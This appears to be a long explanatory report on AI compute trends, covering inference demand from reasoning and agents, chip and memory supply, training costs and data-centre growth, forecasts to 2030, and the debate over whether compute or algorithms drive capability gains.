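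The disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements to slow AI development, many of which depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN calls it "really bad news" for these proposals, because smaller clusters are easier to hide. Another commenter in the thread concludes that a pause could not last as long as its proponents had hoped.

Nesov is less alarmed. He argues that the outcome depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and better methods have since cut the requirement to a third, a secret project would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match a later model. Both of his inputs are guesses. Any reassurance is also temporary, since further improvements in training methods would lower the requirement again.

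### Four causes of growth in inference

Training a model is a single large job, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model. For one request, the arithmetic is roughly:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × (new tokens read + tokens written)

Total demand is this amount multiplied by the number of requests. The number of requests depends on how many users there are and how often they use AI. Longer prompts, reasoning and agents mainly raise the tokens per request or the number of requests per task.

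The simplest of these causes is that people use AI more often. Near-daily use has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Prompts have also become longer, because users now attach documents, images and whole codebases. Reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer. Agents call a model repeatedly during a task. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, gives a range of 20 to 100 turns per task.

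Epoch AI finds that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This growth cannot last long, since a year of it would multiply use by about 4,000. These researchers are also among the most enthusiastic users anywhere and do not pay for the service themselves, so their use gives an idea of what people do with nearly unlimited access but is a poor guide to the average customer.

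### How much computation does one answer take?

DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, allow a simple comparison, because both have 37 billion active parameters. Each token takes about 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion FLOP. Suppose that a user asks a question of 500 tokens and receives an answer of 500 tokens. Without reasoning, the model processes 1,000 tokens:

74 billion × 1,000 = 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP

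With 10,000 tokens of reasoning before the same answer, it processes 11,000:

74 billion × 11,000 ≈ 8.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

With reasoning, the answer takes 11 times as much arithmetic. The increase in hardware time could be larger, because the model writes 21 times as many tokens, and writing tokens uses a chip less efficiently than reading them.

An agent uses much more. Suppose it starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and takes 50 turns. Each turn, it reads 1,000 new tokens, such as the output of a program, and writes 1,000. Without a KV cache, the model would reread the whole conversation at every turn.

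| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Compute | Relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 500 | 500 | 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP | 1× |
| Answer with long reasoning | 500 | 10,500 | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 11× |
| Agent, with a cache | 55,000 | 50,000 | 7.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 105× |
| Agent, without a cache | 2.75 million | 50,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2,800× |

The token counts are only illustrative, and real tasks vary enormously. The formula also underestimates the agent's computing needs, because it leaves out arithmetic that grows with the length of the conversation. Even so, the cache greatly reduces the agent's arithmetic, by a factor of about 27 in this example. The cache also takes up scarce memory, so operators of agent services move some of the cached text to cheaper kinds of memory, as SemiAnalysis describes.

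Training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, so inference overtakes training in total computation once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is about 44 trillion tokens, or 45 billion direct answers, but only 4 billion answers with long reasoning. A service with 100 million users who each asked ten questions a day would reach the threshold in about 45 days without reasoning and in four days with long reasoning.

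### Token volumes at Google

Few companies say how many tokens they process, but Google has published some of the clearest figures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2025 that Google's products and developer services were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times the 9.7 trillion of a year earlier. Google reported 980 trillion in July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that October.

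The number of tokens Google processed each month first grew 50-fold in a year, then about 2.7-fold in roughly half a year, a pace of about sevenfold a year. Growth had slowed sharply but was still faster than that of training compute. At 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, Google was processing about 43 trillion a day, close to the 44 trillion at which inference would use as much compute as the whole initial training of DeepSeek-V3.

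However, token volumes are an unreliable measure of compute. Google runs models of many sizes, and a token from a small model may take a hundredth as much arithmetic as one from a large model. Token counts can also include repeated text that a cache saves the chips from processing again. In the agent example above, a company that counted the full conversation at every turn would report 2.8 million tokens, while a computer with a good cache would process only 105,000. As agents become more common, this kind of count could grow much faster than the amount of computation.

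### How many agents could the available chips run?

Another approach is to estimate how much inference the world's chips could supply. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip, because its supply limits how many AI chips the industry can make. They calculate how many GB300-class chips the projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 would be enough for, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve to estimate how many agents could run at once.

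Stewart estimates that the chips could run about 30 million to 170 million agents on today's most capable models. Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 million to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. The choice of model therefore affects the estimate far more than any likely error in the chip forecast.

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a full-time employee. The 30 million to 170 million frontier agents would therefore work as many hours as roughly 140 million to 720 million people. This comparison counts only hours, and an agent may do more or less in an hour than a person does.

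At 50 tokens per second each, the minimum speed in Nvidia's Endpoints comparison, 30 million agents would write about 130 trillion tokens a day. That is three times the daily volume Google reported in October 2025, which included both the tokens its models read and those they wrote.

These numbers describe capacity, and Stewart says it is an open question whether there will be enough demand to use it. Li and Bye add that delays in building data centres could postpone when the chips come into use. According to Li, capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in the latest year. If ordinary companies began to use agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do, demand could outgrow even this rapidly expanding capacity within months. If agents remain too unreliable for most work, some of the new chips could stand idle, or developers could use them to train larger models.

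## How is demand met when it grows faster than chips improve?

AI developers have met demand mainly by using more chips and running them for longer. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018. With this approach, spending on training has to more than triple each year, and the largest training run takes a growing share of the world's new chips. Training runs can still grow, since the largest known one probably used only about 1% of a year's chip sales. It is less clear whether chip sales can keep growing at their current rate until 2030, because memory is already scarce and annual investment is already close to a trillion dollars.

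### What past growth consisted of

Training compute is the product of chip count, peak speed per chip, utilisation and training time, so its growth can be divided among those four factors. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor for leading models since 2018. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated from the logarithm of its yearly growth rate.

| Factor | Growth per year | Likely range | Share of growth |
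|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Utilisation | about 1.1× | 1.0–1.2 | left out |

The first three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly. Each rate is based on a different set of models because developers often publish only some of these details. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the shares because it had figures for only 22 models. The rate for chip speed rises to 1.6× if the series begins in 2017.

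Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google system trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s in 2024, an increase in cluster size of about 1.46× a year. For Grok 3, released in early 2025, xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, which would raise the average annual growth to between 1.7× and 1.8×.

### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

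Training time is the cheapest factor to increase, because a longer run needs no extra chips. But a developer that starts a long run commits to today's methods and hardware, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and the combined value of better algorithms and cheaper hardware grows at a continuous rate r. A run that lasts L years then achieves:

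result ∝ L × e^(−rL)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×, so r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4. The best length is therefore about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the best length would be under six months.

Training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI's range runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster than before. A developer whose runs now last three months could still triple its training compute by extending them to nine, but compute growing 5× a year triples in about eight months.

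### How fast spending has to grow

The cost of a run rises with training compute and falls as each dollar buys more performance:

growth in cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5× a year and performance per dollar 1.49×, so costs have to grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4× a year. Its separate estimate for the growth of training costs is 3.5×, but the close match is partly luck, because the 5× trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023. If performance per dollar improves by only 30% to 40% a year, costs have to grow by 3.6× to 3.8×. Even at 3.4×, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed three years later by one that costs $38 billion.

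Longer training runs have offset part of this increase. While training times grow 1.4× a year, spending on new chips for the largest run needs to grow only about 2.4× a year. Once training times stop growing, spending has to grow 3.4× a year.

Developers that rent their chips may not benefit from better price-performance when supply is short. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

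### How much of the world's supply would one run take?

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

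The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, which explains the 2.5×, since 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5. Google's TPUs show the same mix of more chips and better ones. Google's manufacturing partner, Broadcom, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in its third quarter of 2026 as in its second, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so each chip was on average about 1.2 times as powerful.

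If the largest training run grows 5× a year and supply grows 2.5×, the run's share of new supply doubles every year. The table shows how long the run would take to reach a quarter of supply, or all of it. The last column uses the slower average growth from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra.

| Share of new supply today | Years to reach 25% | Years to reach 100% | Years to reach 25% if the run grows 3.6× a year |
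|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| 2% | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The true starting share is probably near the top of the table. Analysts count supply in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines by peak 8-bit speed. Suppose each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in training, 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak. If GPT-6 Astra took the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and trained for three months, it needed about 300,000 H100-equivalents. World sales were about 13 million in 2025 and would be about 33 million in 2026 at 2.5× growth, so the share would be about 1% of 2026 sales.

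That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that would move the dates in the first two columns by only a year. The growth rates affect the dates more. At 3.6× a year, a run that starts at 1% of supply would not reach a quarter of it until the mid-2030s.

### Who has the chips now?

A single company would run short of chips long before one training run used a quarter of the world's supply. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic had at least 1 million and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about 5 million, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half. The rest served cloud customers and other Google products. Companies worldwide had bought about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 million to 16 million were installed and running.

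OpenAI and Anthropic together therefore had about 15% to 20% of the working total. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if these rates continued, two companies with a 20% share would double it in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

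Spending has risen similarly. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. About half of that quarter's spending went to capacity rented at short notice. Such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under Anthropic's multi-year contracts, according to its stock-market filing, as quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

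Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is more than 22 years of spending at the third-quarter rate, so the company is planning for much more growth.

### Larger data centres take longer to build

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing power equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year.

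| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

Growth from there to Hyperion would be only about 2.2× a year. Planned dates can change, and sometimes they move earlier. Epoch AI previously expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030.

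That analysis also argued that growth would slow because larger sites take longer to build. xAI completed the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, but a site that draws a gigawatt takes about 2.1 years. For the record to keep doubling every seven months, some company must already be starting a site 12 times as large as today's biggest, with about 18 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists no plan near that size, though companies may not have announced all their plans.

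This may not limit training for a while. At the same assumed speed, all of Colossus 2 could do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, 15 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can also spread a run over several sites. But SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and no company is likely to devote its best site to one training run for nine months.

### Training, experiments and users compete for the same chips

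A developer uses its chips mainly to serve customers, which earns money now, to run experiments that show how to build the next model, and to do the final training run that produces it. The final run is often a small part of the total computing. At the assumed speed, the million H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train.

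GPT-6 Astra probably took a larger share of OpenAI's chips. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing fourfold a year, it had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and the training run would have used about 9% of them for three months. OpenAI could train a model with five times as much compute by giving the run nearly half its chips, but that would leave fewer for customers and experiments. The increase would cover about one year of growth at the 5× trend, and OpenAI could not repeat it.

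In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI, whose figures draw on company projections reported by The Information. Research and development thus took about 60% of the total. That share may have changed since then, because revenue has grown rapidly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. It describes a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute used to produce better models.

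Customers notice when this loop runs short of chips. Kim (2026) reported in April that heavy users were reaching their limits after a few prompts and planning their work around peak hours. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though nearly $700 billion of capital spending was expected from hyperscalers that year.

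Newer chips ease the shortage more for inference than for training, because their capacity to run agents has grown faster than their raw computing power. If customer demand stopped growing for long enough, a developer could use some of that improvement to serve the same customers with fewer chips and move the freed chips to training.

Companies also rent chips from one another. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Such deals leave Anthropic dependent on competitors. In its filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic is therefore arranging to lease its own data centres, which partners will build and run.

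### Memory is the tightest limit

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of the world's advanced memory chips. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one of the three, SK Hynix, has sold its output through 2029. Another, Micron, has presold at least $150 billion of supply. Faisal also says that AI data centres will take more than 70% of the high-end memory made in 2026. If so, diverting the rest to AI would increase the data centres' supply by a factor of 1.4 at most. Any further growth would have to come from new factories or from chips that do more with the same memory.

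Predictions of when the shortage will end vary. SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, told Fortune that the worst would last until mid-2027 and that supply was unlikely to balance demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Both companies gain if buyers believe the shortage will last, so the advance sales are better evidence than the predictions. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that the industry could instead end up with too much capacity. That risk gives memory makers a reason to expand cautiously, which would prolong the shortage.

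### Power and finance

AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will each need 4 to 16 gigawatts, even after accounting for more efficient chips. That is roughly two to eight times OpenAI's total data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which was 1.9 gigawatts.

Money has been easier to find than many expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt that funds an expansion Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt pays for Google TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold,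 and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the part without a guarantee. Some of that difference is because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Another $15 billion or so pays for five data centres, and Google is giving similar support.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The evidence supports this for 2026, but it comes from one company during a boom. If the boom ended, Broadcom and Google might have to pay out on their guarantees just as their own sales fell. The hyperscalers also have less spare cash than before. Epoch AI projected in June that their combined capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

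Anthropic's revenue grew 47% that quarter, down from 144% in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7× a year, slightly faster than its spending on compute has grown. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, but only because of $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

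### Forecasts to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to limit growth first, followed by the capacity to manufacture chips. Delays in communication between chips would stop growth only at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more. The memory shortage suggests that manufacturing may limit growth at least as much as power.

The next table projects the GPT-6 Astra estimate four years ahead at different growth rates. The last column assumes a nine-month run at the same speed per H100-equivalent as before.

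| Growth per year | Assumption | Largest run in September 2030 | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | The trend since 2020 continues | 5.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 63 million |
| 3.6× | The average since GPT-3 continues | 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 17 million |
| 2.5× | Training grows with current chip sales | 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 million |
| 1.5× | Spending stays flat and chips improve | 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.5 million |

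Epoch AI's 2024 forecast lies between the top two rows. Reaching it would take about 21 million H100-equivalents running for nine months, slightly more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Assuming OpenAI's 2025 power use per chip and a 30% yearly gain in efficiency, they would draw roughly 8 gigawatts, well within the range from Epoch AI and EPRI.

Even the 63 million in the top row would be only about 5% of world sales in 2030 if sales kept growing 2.5× a year. But with chips improving 49% a year, investment would have to keep rising 70% a year to sustain that growth. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Four more years of 70% growth would bring it to more than $8 trillion. The forecasts therefore depend more on whether the whole industry can keep expanding than on whether one developer can get enough chips.

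Epoch AI has become more cautious about whether this growth can last. In September 2025, its *AI in 2030* judged that growth in compute, investment and energy would probably continue to 2030. It named investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most likely reasons for a change of pace. By May 2026, Epoch AI was warning that the leading developers could lose the ability to grow faster than the industry within a few years. To grow 4× a year after that, investment would have to rise about 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

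One forecast of world supply has so far been, if anything, too low. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027's scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that supply would grow 2.25× a year from March 2025, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. It implied about 18 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million sold. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

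*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. If this means that each doubling takes three to four times as long, growth would fall from 5× a year to about 1.5× to 1.7×. That is close to the bottom row of the table, where companies stop increasing their budgets and rely on better chips. Total computing power would still rise for years, because each year's purchases would add to the chips already installed.

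## What do these trends imply for the pace of AI capability?

Better chips contribute only about an eighth of the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. Higher spending and better algorithms contribute the rest, so hardware trends alone are a poor basis for forecasting AI capability. Researchers disagree about whether physical compute or algorithms matter more, and some think compute now matters mainly because developers need it for experiments. Measured capability began to rise faster in 2024, when developers changed how they trained their models, and before Nvidia's Blackwell chips were widely used.

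### One year of growth in effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to produce the same model with the algorithms of a base year:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain since the base year

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year. A year later, it trains a second model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need only a sixth as much computation for the same result. The second model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 times that of the first.

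Training compute currently grows about 5× a year, because annual spending rises about 3.4× and each dollar buys 1.49× as much performance as the year before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

| Factor | Growth per year | Plausible range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.3–1.66× | 12% |
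| Spending on the largest run | 3.4× | 2–4× | 36% |
| Algorithms | 6× | 3–10× | 53% |
| Effective compute | 30× | 9–60× | |

The shares are logarithmic, as in the earlier breakdown of training compute. For chips, the calculation is ln 1.49 ÷ ln 30, or 0.40 ÷ 3.40. (Rounding makes the column add up to 101%.)

The ranges are judgements. The range for chips runs from an older estimate of 30% a year to the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval. The range for spending assumes that training compute grows 3× to 6× a year. For algorithms, the low end is the 3× a year that Epoch AI assumed when it calculated the best length for a training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, mentions the high end, 10×, as a rumoured figure for AI companies. Across these ranges, better chips contribute 6% to 23%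 of the growth, and chips and spending together contribute 32% to 62%, so we can't tell from these figures whether compute or algorithms contribute more.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic gains

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it by comparing how much computation older and newer models needed to reach the same level of capability.

To do this, they need a scale that covers both old and new models, although no single test suits both. Ho and colleagues built one with item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In its standard form, the expected score on a benchmark is:

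expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to many results at once estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that this works even if each model has taken only some of the benchmarks.

The sixfold estimate also relies on figures for each model's training compute, which are often outsiders' guesses. If analysts have overestimated these figures for recent models, as Anthropic says they have for Claude, algorithms have improved faster than estimated.

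A controlled experiment avoids that problem but has to be small. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using different combinations of the published model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9× a year.

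This is far below sixfold, but the experiment covered only initial training with public methods, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 330,000 times as much computation as the experiment's largest runs. Researchers also use the word "algorithms" loosely here, since most of the measured gain came from choosing and filtering text.

### Why compute and algorithms do not simply multiply

Some algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson gives the invented example of a mixture-of-experts design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of the apparent algorithmic gain then depends on having more compute.

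He explains the problem through the way he thinks companies measure their progress, again with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. With its 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it reports an algorithmic gain of 3.3×. But if it ran the new algorithms at the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the result would match only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old ones, a gain of 2.5×. The tenfold growth in effective compute therefore has three parts:

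10 ≈ 3 (more compute) × 2.5 (better algorithms at the old scale) × 1.33 (extra benefit at the new scale)

The last factor would disappear if compute stopped growing. A forecaster who assumed a chip shortage but kept the full 3.3× for algorithms would overestimate progress.

Davidson thinks the error is small if companies compare algorithms every few months, because training runs grow little in that time. The error could be large over several years. The sixfold estimate probably includes some of this benefit, so the table may overstate the contribution of algorithms and understate that of compute. The same effect could explain part of the gap between that estimate and the result of Patel and Han's experiment.

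### Why measured capability does not follow the hardware trend

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose scale is described above, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares periods instead of model types and reports a similar result, with the top score rising 90% faster from April 2024 than before. A benchmark from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, shows a smaller acceleration of 40% from October 2024.

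The same growth in training compute can come with different gains on the index. At 5× a year, training compute rises tenfold in about 17 months, and in that time the index would rise by about 9 points at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one. A forecast made in early 2024 from the relationship between compute and capability at that time would have badly underestimated progress over the next two years.

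The change in training method is a much better explanation than the timing of chip improvements. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled, but that rise came from Blackwell, and reasoning models were out before most buyers had switched to it.

OpenAI's models show how large the effect of that change was. The table compares their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after initial training, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added many private benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. The numbers come from 机器之心.

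| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, yet the later model scored 10.5 points more. These comparisons show that the size and quality of the initial training run are not enough to predict capability. They do not show that compute is unimportant, because reinforcement learning also requires it.

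### The case that physical compute sets the pace

Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better models, and the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. No other input has such a long and well-documented record of growth. Some algorithms work only at large scale, which supports this view because compute then deserves some of the credit usually given to algorithms.

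GPT-4.5 is also evidence for the value of scale. It was larger than OpenAI's other models of the period and predicted text better, although it lacked the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable.

Compute, data and algorithms all improved together, which weakens this argument because the long-run record cannot show how much each one contributed. OpenAI's pretraining results also fit the argument poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Chip performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold in that time. OpenAI may have kept its models small to make them cheap to run, in which case the extra hardware went to serving customers and reinforcement learning. Even so, better hardware evidently did not automatically improve pretraining.

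### The case that algorithms now dominate

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, believes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capability. According to 机器之心, he even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for a single training run. His most direct evidence is that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that amount. He also published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, two weeks after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published that of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

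Pretraining loss is the kind of measure MLPerf uses as a target for language models. Pachocki prefers it to ordinary benchmarks because it summarises many abilities in one number and does not run out of hard questions. The two companies use different test data, so only the trend within each company is informative.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1, March 2023 | 0.313 |
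| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 0.279 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2, autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 |

The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest from 机器之心.

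*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss and finds that it fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Chips did not improve anything like seven times as fast in 2026, so they cannot explain the change.

Anthropic's acceleration was milder. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then by roughly 0.025 a year up to Fable 5.2, or by 0.031 if the comparison ends with the unreleased model. Some of the increase may come from comparing a mid-sized Sonnet model with the larger Fable class. Ending with an unreleased model also makes progress look faster than a comparison of release dates would.

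A falling loss does not by itself show that algorithms are improving, because using more compute also lowers the loss. Kaplan's argument requires both a falling loss and low training compute, and Anthropic has disclosed low training compute only for "most" of its models. His claim is plausible for Anthropic, but the evidence for the whole industry is weaker.

OpenAI's measurements may also have technical problems. The test data come from OpenAI's own code, and the company concedes that the sample is small. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison if the company did not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts this.

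Capability would be hard to forecast even from a perfect loss curve. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. When OpenAI reaches that range depends almost entirely on whether the recent trend, which is less than a year old, continues. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, it would take two and a half to four months at the recent rate, but about one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier one.

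Capability could also rise even if loss stops falling. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it is plausible that today's initial training is good enough for reinforcement learning and similar methods to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

### The case that compute matters mainly for experiments

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. On this view, a single training run needs only a small share of the chips, and more chips speed up progress mainly by helping researchers find better algorithms. AI systems that design experiments increase the demand for compute to run them.

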